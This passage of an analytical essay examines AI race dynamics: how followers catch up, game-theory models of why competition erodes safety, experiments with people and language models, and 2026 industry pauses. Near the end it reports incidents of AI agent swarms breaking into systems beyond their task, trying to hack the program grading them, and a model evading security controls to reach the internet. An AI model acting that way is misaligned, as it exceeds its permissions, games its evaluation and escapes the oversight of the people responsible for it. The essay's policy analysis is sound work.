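A shortage of computing power slows the loop, which makes a head start of a few months matter less. But chips are much harder to copy than software. A follower that obtains the leader's model but has a tenth of its computing power can run only a tenth as many copies. The leader can also earn more from its better model and spend the money on chips, so its lead may grow even if the software loop is below the threshold. Investors now fund much of the spending in expectation of later returns, which lets a follower with rich backers keep up for a time.

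Data may be the scarcer input. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement between Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI. Davidson expects AI to find ways of learning from much less data. Humans show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, vastly less practice than a self-driving car needs. Where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, AI can already produce its own practice material.

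Reed argues that much of what AI would need to learn about research does not exist as data yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, it would take months of recording just to start, and the first attempt would fail. Small delays like these could add several years to the process. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says that the work depends on a small number of experts and that rushing it produces "slop".

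Reed's account seems stronger for skills outside software. For AI research, companies can record their own experts at work, and METR found no sign that data would run short within a year. Progress could therefore be fast in software and much slower elsewhere. A company with that kind of lead would have the best coding and mathematics systems without being far ahead in medicine or manufacturing.

### How followers catch up

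Followers can learn from a leader's product by using it. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the weaker model some of the stronger one's ability for much less than the original cost. Large companies do this with their own systems to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude without permission. The publication Transformer describes the effect of distillation as multiplying a small company's computing power severalfold.

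Researchers also spread ideas when they change jobs. A training method may take a year of failed experiments to find but only an afternoon to explain. Meta's $100 million signing bonuses could buy this kind of knowledge, among other things. Automation might reduce this leak, since fewer people would understand the work in detail, but the knowledge would then be in models and records that someone could steal.

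Publication also gives knowledge away, even when it is meant to inform the public about risk. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that a full account of what drives the acceleration might give others "a roadmap". McCandlish admitted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. The explanation also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, but the danger is real if other companies could use the methods.

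Parker Whitfill, a METR researcher and one of Cunningham's co-authors, doubts that self-improvement would secure a leader's position. If a company's model builds a better second model, which builds a better third, and the company sells access to the third, a rival could use it to build a fourth. The rival would then be ahead, and would have spent far less because it did not develop the earlier models. The leader might forbid customers to use its model to build competing systems, but Whitfill asks how it would enforce the ban, legally or technically.

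The usual reply is that the leader wouldn't sell its best model. It could keep that model for its own research and sell weaker or narrower ones, or just what its AI makes. It could also limit each customer's usage, since running thousands of AI researchers takes a great deal of computing power. OpenAI has already taken a smaller step by hiding the full reasoning of some of its models from customers, which makes those models harder to imitate.

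How much a leader gains from secrecy depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a follower needs three months to copy any model it can buy. If the leader sells every model at once, it stays three months ahead. If it uses each model privately for six months before selling it, it stays nine months ahead. If capability grows 10% a month, the delay widens the capability gap from 1.33-fold to 2.4-fold, which may not be worth six months of lost sales. At 50% a month, the gap widens from 3.4-fold to 38-fold.

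Whitfill's objection is therefore strong while progress is slow enough that companies prefer to sell their best models, and weaker once a few months make a large difference. Theft could still defeat secrecy, however fast progress is. Someone who stole the trained parameters of the leader's best model would have that model at once, though they would still need the computers to run it and the know-how to improve it.

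## How competition lowers investment in safety

A developer in a race has a reason to skimp on safety, because caution gives rivals time to catch up while everyone shares the harm from a disaster. Game theorists have calculated how much safety competitors would give up in simplified races, and researchers have recently run such races as experiments with people and with AI systems.

### One winner, one disaster

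*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) describes a hypothetical race between several teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. After that, only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If it is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

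µ measures how much capability matters relative to recklessness. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, while teams' capabilities range over ten points. If µ is 0.1, the least capable team can catch up with the most capable one by lowering its safety level by 0.1.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

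If teams know neither their own capability nor one another's, all *n* teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, we can consider a team that lowers its safety level by 0.01.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, however many teams there are. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI is safe with probability *s* in either case and the team gets *e* more if the AI is its own. The team therefore gains 0.01 × *s* × *e*/µ.
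- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster 0.01 more likely. This costs it 0.01/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = µ / (*n* × *e*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. If all teams were safer than this, each would gain by cutting back, and if all were less safe, each would gain by adding precautions.

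With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win and so cares less about the danger in its own system, while cutting safety still improves its odds of winning by as much as before. Greater enmity (*e*) also raises the risk, because teams value beating a rival more. If *e* falls to 0.5 and µ stays at 1, two teams choose complete safety.

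As in the prisoner's dilemma, this equilibrium leaves everyone worse off than restraint would. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team wins half the time and the winner succeeds half the time, for an average payoff of 0.25 each. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have averaged 0.5.

### Why knowing more can make it worse

If each team learns its own capability but not the others', a weak team knows that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. In equilibrium, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x* / (*e* × (*n* − 1) + 1). With two teams (*n* = 2) and an enmity of 1 (*e* = 1), each team's safety level is half its capability. If the maximum capability µ is 1, a team at that maximum chooses 0.5, the same as a team that doesn't know its own capability, and every other team chooses less.

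If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up and chooses a safety level of 0.5, and enmity is 1, which means the runner-up gets nothing if the leader wins. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level slightly under 0.3, which gives it nearly a 30% chance of a successful AI, so it takes the risk. The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety level to 0.2, because the runner-up could then win only by dropping every precaution, which makes disaster certain. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

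Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every column, but it can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

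In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the ignorant case, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI or which approach would work. Companies now publish benchmark scores and can try one another's products, so the industry has moved towards the public case. But companies still can't see their rivals' unreleased models, so they know only part of each rival's position.

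### Where the model is unrealistic

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that a company might invest far more in safety once its leaders believed their next system could be catastrophic. The reader doubted that teams' knowledge of their own progress adds to the danger, because a company that learned it was close to powerful AI might slow down. The objection is reasonable, but the company's rivals may also be close by then. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and whether they race or pause depends partly on how far capability is ahead of safety.

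Companies profit from having the best AI at every stage of the race, not only from reaching a final goal first. This could either reduce or improve safety. Companies face pressure to cut corners long before anyone builds a dangerous system, but a company whose early products fail loses customers while there is still time to learn from the failure.

The model also treats safety as a pure cost. Some safety work, such as training a system to do what users ask, makes a product better, so competition gives companies a reason to do it. The model applies to precautions that customers never notice, such as checking whether a system would deceive its developers.

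A third objection was that nothing in the model is specific to AI, because the same equations could describe a race for bioengineering or a superweapon. This doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it means the equations don't show how dangerous AI is. That depends on µ and *e*, which nobody has measured.

### Whether more rivals mean more danger

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) keeps the trade-off between safety and winning but changes who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong's model, the losing teams stop work when one team wins, whereas in Polborn's, every player ends up with a product and the least restrained player sets the level of danger for all. A player that is more careful than its least careful rival falls behind without making anyone safer. All players therefore settle on the same level of restraint, and the player that most wants to win determines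 that level.

In Polborn's model, a player gets −1 for a catastrophe, 0 for losing and a positive payoff for winning. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, at first treated the payoff for winning as zero. When colleagues warned that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision pure fantasy, since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right theory.

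Polborn concludes that competition is most dangerous with two rivals. As players join, a small gain in power is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less reason to loosen its restrictions. But according to his formula, going from two players to three reduces this temptation only if the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the temptation grows until there are four players. His conclusion is plausible for companies that fear extinction, but not for companies that think the worst case is a costly accident. The number of players matters less than how much a technical advantage improves the chance of winning. If a slight advantage almost guarantees victory, all players drop their restrictions, even when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe.

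*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm uses a larger share for speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

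In the earlier model, an extra rival makes any small advantage less decisive, while in the later one it leaves every firm with fewer resources and more competitors. The later model's assumption about resources fits experienced AI researchers, whom companies hire away from one another. It fits money less well, since a new company often brings its own investors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect a negative payoff from reaching AGI. This can be rational if, for example, a firm values its own safe AGI at 10, a rival's at 0 and a catastrophe at −100, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever builds AGI first. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it, the firm expects −20 from staying out, so it does better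 to try to win. An article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) suggests that this could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the technology. Rules that bind every firm would let them all stop racing.

Like Clune's argument from inevitability, this argument is weaker if the firm's entry speeds up its rivals. *The Suicide Region* (2025) models the release of AGI as a financial option that a company can exercise now or later. In this model, too, firms race towards an outcome with negative expected value. The paper argues that the race stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves.

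In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more money always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because each firm can fund more safety work as well as faster development. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with only a few developers.

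### How large each pressure might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the reasons for racing. (Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the Gans who modelled the paper clip economy.) In the paper's model, three companies race through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each company uses half of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable and 5% for safety research. The period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, two figures that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

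If the companies slow down, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability, so each month of delay reduces the total hazard of disaster over the whole period. Gan asks how large this reduction must be for a company to accept another month of delay.

A company that delays by a month loses about 0.25% of what it stands to gain because money is worth more now than later, and another 2.5% because it becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, for a total of 2.75%. But when only one of three companies delays, the hazard falls by only a third as much as when all three do. The company therefore refuses to delay by a month unless the same delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%. If one rule set the pace for all three, none would fall behind the others, and a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

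Of the 8.25%, Gan attributes 0.25 percentage points to impatience, 0.50 to harm that falls on the other companies, and 7.5 to the contest for the prize. The table shows what happens in the model when either of the last two is removed. The 37 months come from putting Gan's research share into his formula for the length of the period.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
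|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Being faster doesn't help a company win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Companies compete for the prize, but each counts all the harm its speed does to the others | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| One rule sets the pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest explains 65% of the 69-percentage-point gap in the chance of catastrophe between the race and the common rule. This is an average over the two orders in which the contest and the companies' disregard for harm to one another can be removed. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 points. Removing it after the companies come to count the harm to one another closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because a company that ignores two thirds of the harm gives every private reason to hurry, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to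 the harm. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the disregard for harm to other companies becomes the larger cause.

These sizes depend on Gan's assumptions and are not measurements of the industry. Gan assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, then set the importance of speed in the contest to produce that result. The 7.5% is what remains after accounting for impatience and shared harm. Results also change sharply with small changes in the assumptions. Two racing companies use 11% of their computing power for capability research, while four use 95%, the most the model allows. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed, or its chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no value for the importance of speed leads companies to use the assumed half.

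The model's most important omission is customers. A company in the model loses no revenue that it cares about when it moves computers from customers to research, but real companies need that revenue to buy more computers. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much computing companies would move to research. It also includes only the companies' own losses from a catastrophe, so even its common rule does not show what would be best for the public.

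Gan's model shows a problem with policies that only require more safety work. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. If such audits pushed every company to raise its safety share from 5% of computing power to 25%, the companies in Gan's model would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, taking all the computing power that had served customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to 54%, but with the same safety share and a common rule on pace, it would be 4%.

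Companies also speed up when safety methods improve. In Gan's model, if each month of safety research taught a quarter more and companies kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Most of the safety gain remains, and the model probably overstates the loss because it leaves out customer revenue.

One company slowing down voluntarily has a limited effect. If one of the three slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to that pace without a rule. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies publish late and incompletely, and that publishing would also help foreign rivals.

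### People in a small race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

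Only the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Races lasted nine rounds on average. Two players who choose safely in all nine rounds tie and earn 59 units each. If one makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize. Even with the maximum risk at 90%, one unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units while the rival gets fewer than 9. But if both always choose the unsafe option, they tie again and can expect only about 7 units each.

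People chose the unsafe option in 64% of rounds when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was 60% or 90%. These figures and those that follow leave out each player's first round. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected players' general willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

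They then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were roughly 1.8 to 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, depending on the analysis. Someone who would otherwise choose the unsafe option half the time would choose it about 65% to 70% of the time.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a player was behind was associated with about 1.3 times higher odds of an unsafe choice. That result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. When only one player had chosen the unsafe option in the previous round, that player was instead slightly more likely to choose it again when ahead. A simpler analysis that ignored the previous round's combination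 of choices found no clear effect of position.

The true effect of falling behind could still be larger than measured. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so people who like taking risks tend to end up ahead, which hides any extra risk-taking by those who are behind. A cleaner test would place players ahead or behind at random.

The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe development, because every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize. Showing that would require comparing them with people who developed the technology alone or competed for a smaller prize. A setback also harmed only the winner, whereas in the models of Armstrong and Gan a disaster ruins everyone. A shared danger might make people more careful, or less careful if they expect their rival to cause the disaster anyway. Online participants playing for a few pounds are also in a very different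 position from executives who answer to investors, regulators and their own staff.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, with Fernández Domingos and Han among the co-authors. They compared seven AI models, with 60 sets of choices from each, with 340 of the people in the earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, the average shares of unsafe choices were:

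| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

These results don't generally support Oesterheld's suggestion that AI systems might race harder than people, since three of the seven models were clearly more cautious than people and three were clearly less cautious. But most of the models were small, cheap versions, and all of them were playing a company, so the results provide little evidence about how a misaligned system would treat a real rival.

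Individual AI models also varied less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into 11 common patterns. People's games fell into all 11, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into only three, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. If many companies took advice from the same model, they might therefore all take safety risks, or all avoid them, in the same circumstances.

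Pham and colleagues used a game-theoretic benchmark in which successful strategies spread through a population. Its predictions were also more extreme than people's actual behavior. It predicted 99% unsafe play when the maximum risk was 10%, 98% when it was 60%, and 2% when it was 90%, but people's behavior barely changed between 60% and 90%. This is a reason to distrust the sudden jumps in theoretical models of races, such as the rise from 11% to 50% to 95% in Gan's model as companies join.

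In separate races with three to five players, unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. But the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players, so these results are a poor test of the theories about how many rivals are too many.

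An AI model may also play without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The researchers also replaced the names of the two choices with the letters P and Q and varied the story around the game. Changing the story shifted unsafe play by as much as 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but made no difference when Q did. Stronger models probably follow the game better, but nobody ran the same checks on the seven.

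Instructions had the largest effect. Changing the described willingness of a company's executive to take risks from the lowest to the highest of six levels raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An AI agent's behaviour in a race may therefore depend more on how its company describes the job than on the state of the race.

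## When competing companies can slow down together

In Gan's model, a single rule on pace for all companies would remove most of the danger, but no government has made such a rule. Companies might still slow down together without one. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can keep their prices high without discussing it, because each knows that the other would respond to a price cut by cutting its own prices. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works out when two AI firms that care only about profit could sustain this kind of restraint.

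### A race with a safety line

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total progress it has made. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or how well institutions are prepared, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

There is no risk of disaster while both firms' capability is level with safety or behind it. Once the leader's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because the systems that got ahead of safety still exist. The risk lasts until safety catches up.

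A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and an interest rate of 3 per unit of time, which measures how much the firms prefer money now to money later. These numbers are convenient, not realistic. They give the following growth rates for profit:

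- If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at 2 − 1 = 1.
- If both advance at the speed of safety, it grows at half that rate, 0.5.
- If one races and the other keeps to the speed of safety, the racer's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the other's at 1 − 1 = 0.

Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance beyond safety. A firm's future profits are then worth 1 / (interest rate − growth + hazard) times what it now earns per unit of time. At a hazard of 0.9, racing together is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.34. Keeping to the speed of safety lowers growth to 0.5 but removes the hazard, so it is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.40. The table applies this formula to three hazards.

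| Hazard | Both race | Both keep to the speed of safety | One races and the other never responds (value to the racer) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.56 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.42 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Pacing only |

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always race. In the pacing pattern, the firms advance together at the speed of safety when they are level, and a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example, and only pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 1. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria.

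The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing. If the hazard is below that cutoff, racing is worth the risk to them. No promise or threat can then keep a firm at the slower speed, because a firm that races alone faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much.

"Low" risk here means low enough for the firms to accept. At a hazard of 0.3, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is about 26%. The firms accept this because they would lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. Below the lower cutoff, the firms would rather race than slow down together, so better inspections or more trust between them would not change what they do.

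The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets by racing while its rival keeps to the speed of safety. If the danger is above this cutoff, it outweighs that gain. Between the cutoffs, a firm would race if it were certain that its rival would never respond, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The prospect of a response makes the game more like Conitzer's candle house, in which each player holds back if confident that the other will.

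The real hazard probably grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh account for this with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to a firm whose capability starts level with safety. In one example, the hazard rises by 6.4 for each unit of distance, so it reaches 3.2 after one unit of time spent racing. The effective hazard is only 0.9, because firms with an interest rate of 3 care little about what happens that far ahead. More patient firms would give later dangers more weight, which would favour pacing.

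Faster progress on safety also favours pacing. If *g* rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because a firm that keeps pace with safety progress gives up less by not racing. As in Gan's model, firms speed up when safety methods improve, but firms that pace move no faster than safety progress allows.

Firms whose capabilities have already outpaced safety will find it harder to start pacing. They must first pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that the pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 0.12 units of time. If catching up takes longer, both firms do better to keep racing, even though they would have preferred to pace from the start.

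### Why slowing alone fails

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather pace than race, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. If they are level and one slows to the speed of safety while the other keeps racing, the danger is as great as before because it depends on the racer's distance from safety. The slower firm's profit also stops growing, so its future is worth 1 / (3 − 0 + 0.9), or about 0.26, compared with 0.34 if it had raced.

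A firm that is slightly ahead can gain a little safety by slowing down, because neither firm gets ahead of safety until the follower catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is level with safety and the follower is 0.1 behind, so a follower that races catches up in 0.2 units of time. If the follower keeps racing after that, the leader has to race too. The leader's initial slowdown is then worth 0.3396 to it, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing all along, because it gave up its lead for a brief period of safety. But if the follower slows down after catching up, the leader's initial slowdown is worth about 0.37, by the paper's formula. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do.

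A firm can influence that expectation by making its restraint conditional on its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms between the cutoffs can sustain pacing if each keeps to the speed of safety until the other departs from it, then races forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that always races.

An unconditional promise to pause removes the threat that a firm will race if its rival does. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm whose rival will never respond gets 0.42 by racing and 0.40 by pacing, so it races. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). A promise to pause if rivals do the same would give them more reason to slow down than the promise Anthropic dropped. But dropping that promise gives rivals no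 incentive to slow down unless Anthropic replaces it with a conditional one that they believe.

Companies also have reasons to pause that the model leaves out. A company that thinks its own next system is dangerous can avoid releasing that system whatever its rivals do. In Gan's model, each company's speed adds to the hazard, so if one company out of three slows down, the danger falls considerably. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the distance between the leader and safety matters. Reality is probably in between, since a second dangerous system adds risk but not as much as the first.

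### Rivals that keep their best models secret

In the analysis so far, each firm could see its rival's progress and respond at once. Real companies have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it.

Suppose two firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. The cheat's profits rise once its better models reach the market, and only then does the other firm find out. By the time the rival responds, the cheat has a lead that it keeps for as long as both race. If it takes *L* units of time to detect the cheating, the paper's formula makes cheating worth

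1/2.4 − *e*^(−2.4*L*) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)

with an interest rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9. If detection is immediate, this is 0.34, the value of an ordinary race. As *L* grows, it approaches 0.42, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. Pacing is worth 0.40, and the value of cheating passes that figure when *L* is about 0.61. By this arithmetic from the paper's formula, pacing survives only if a firm that departs from it is detected within about 0.61 units of time. A cheat that stayed hidden for that long would have a lead of 0.30 units of capability, which gives it about 36% more profit than it would earn against a rival that had kept level.

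The limit on how long cheating can go undetected depends heavily on the hazard, falling from about 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7 to 0.09 at 0.6. Lower hazards therefore require faster detection. If the hazard is 1 or more, a firm gains nothing by cheating, however long it can hide it. Even with quick detection, two firms that expect each other to race will still do so.

Nobody knows the real values of α, β or the hazard, so the units can't be converted into months. Firms might still gain by showing one another their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide this information.

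This version of the model understates the danger of secrecy in one respect, because it assumes that a hidden AI system can't cause a disaster until the firm deploys it. But several of the incidents that alarmed the industry in 2026 happened during internal tests.

### How dangerous companies think the race is

Those incidents are one reason executives began to argue for slowing down. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures from July to September that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' systems. In September, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call on companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He was especially concerned about the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was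 grading it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His other concern was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In the model, both concerns raise the effective hazard, which can move companies from a range where they can only race to one where they could pace. A different view of the danger is enough to cause that change, without a new law or promise.

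Small incidents may have less effect than this suggests. The disaster in the model destroys both firms' profits, whereas an ordinary break-in mostly hurts the company responsible. That company then has a reason to fix its own system, but its rivals have little reason to slow down. Amodei urged every leading company to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Companies concerned only with profit would do so only if they expected a similar incident of their own or a disaster large enough to affect everyone.

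Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. AI models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he thought safety researchers could have done little with the extra time. Now he thinks current AI models offer so much to study that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the model's assumption that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do is wrong, because safety research needs capable AI models to work on. That is plausible, but it is also a convenient belief for a company that wants to build the next AI model, and without some limit it would always justify putting off a pause.

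Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round security controls and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, on top of dozens it had already moved. The company will extend the delay if its safety and security work hasn't progressed enough by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

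It isn't clear that anyone responded to these steps by slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, points out that Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, although the head of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves released new models within minutes of each other ten days after the September essay. But a model released in November reflects decisions made months earlier, so release dates are a poor measure of a company's current speed. A company needs information from inside its rivals to judge whether they have slowed down.

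### Who would notice a racer

OpenAI describes this problem in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published a few hours after Anthropic's announcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* summarises the piece as saying that the September halt brought a real competitive disadvantage, and that without shared standards a company that slows down can't know whether others are doing the same.

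Amodei's main answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert with roughly the access of an employee. He calls these evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for its rivals. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

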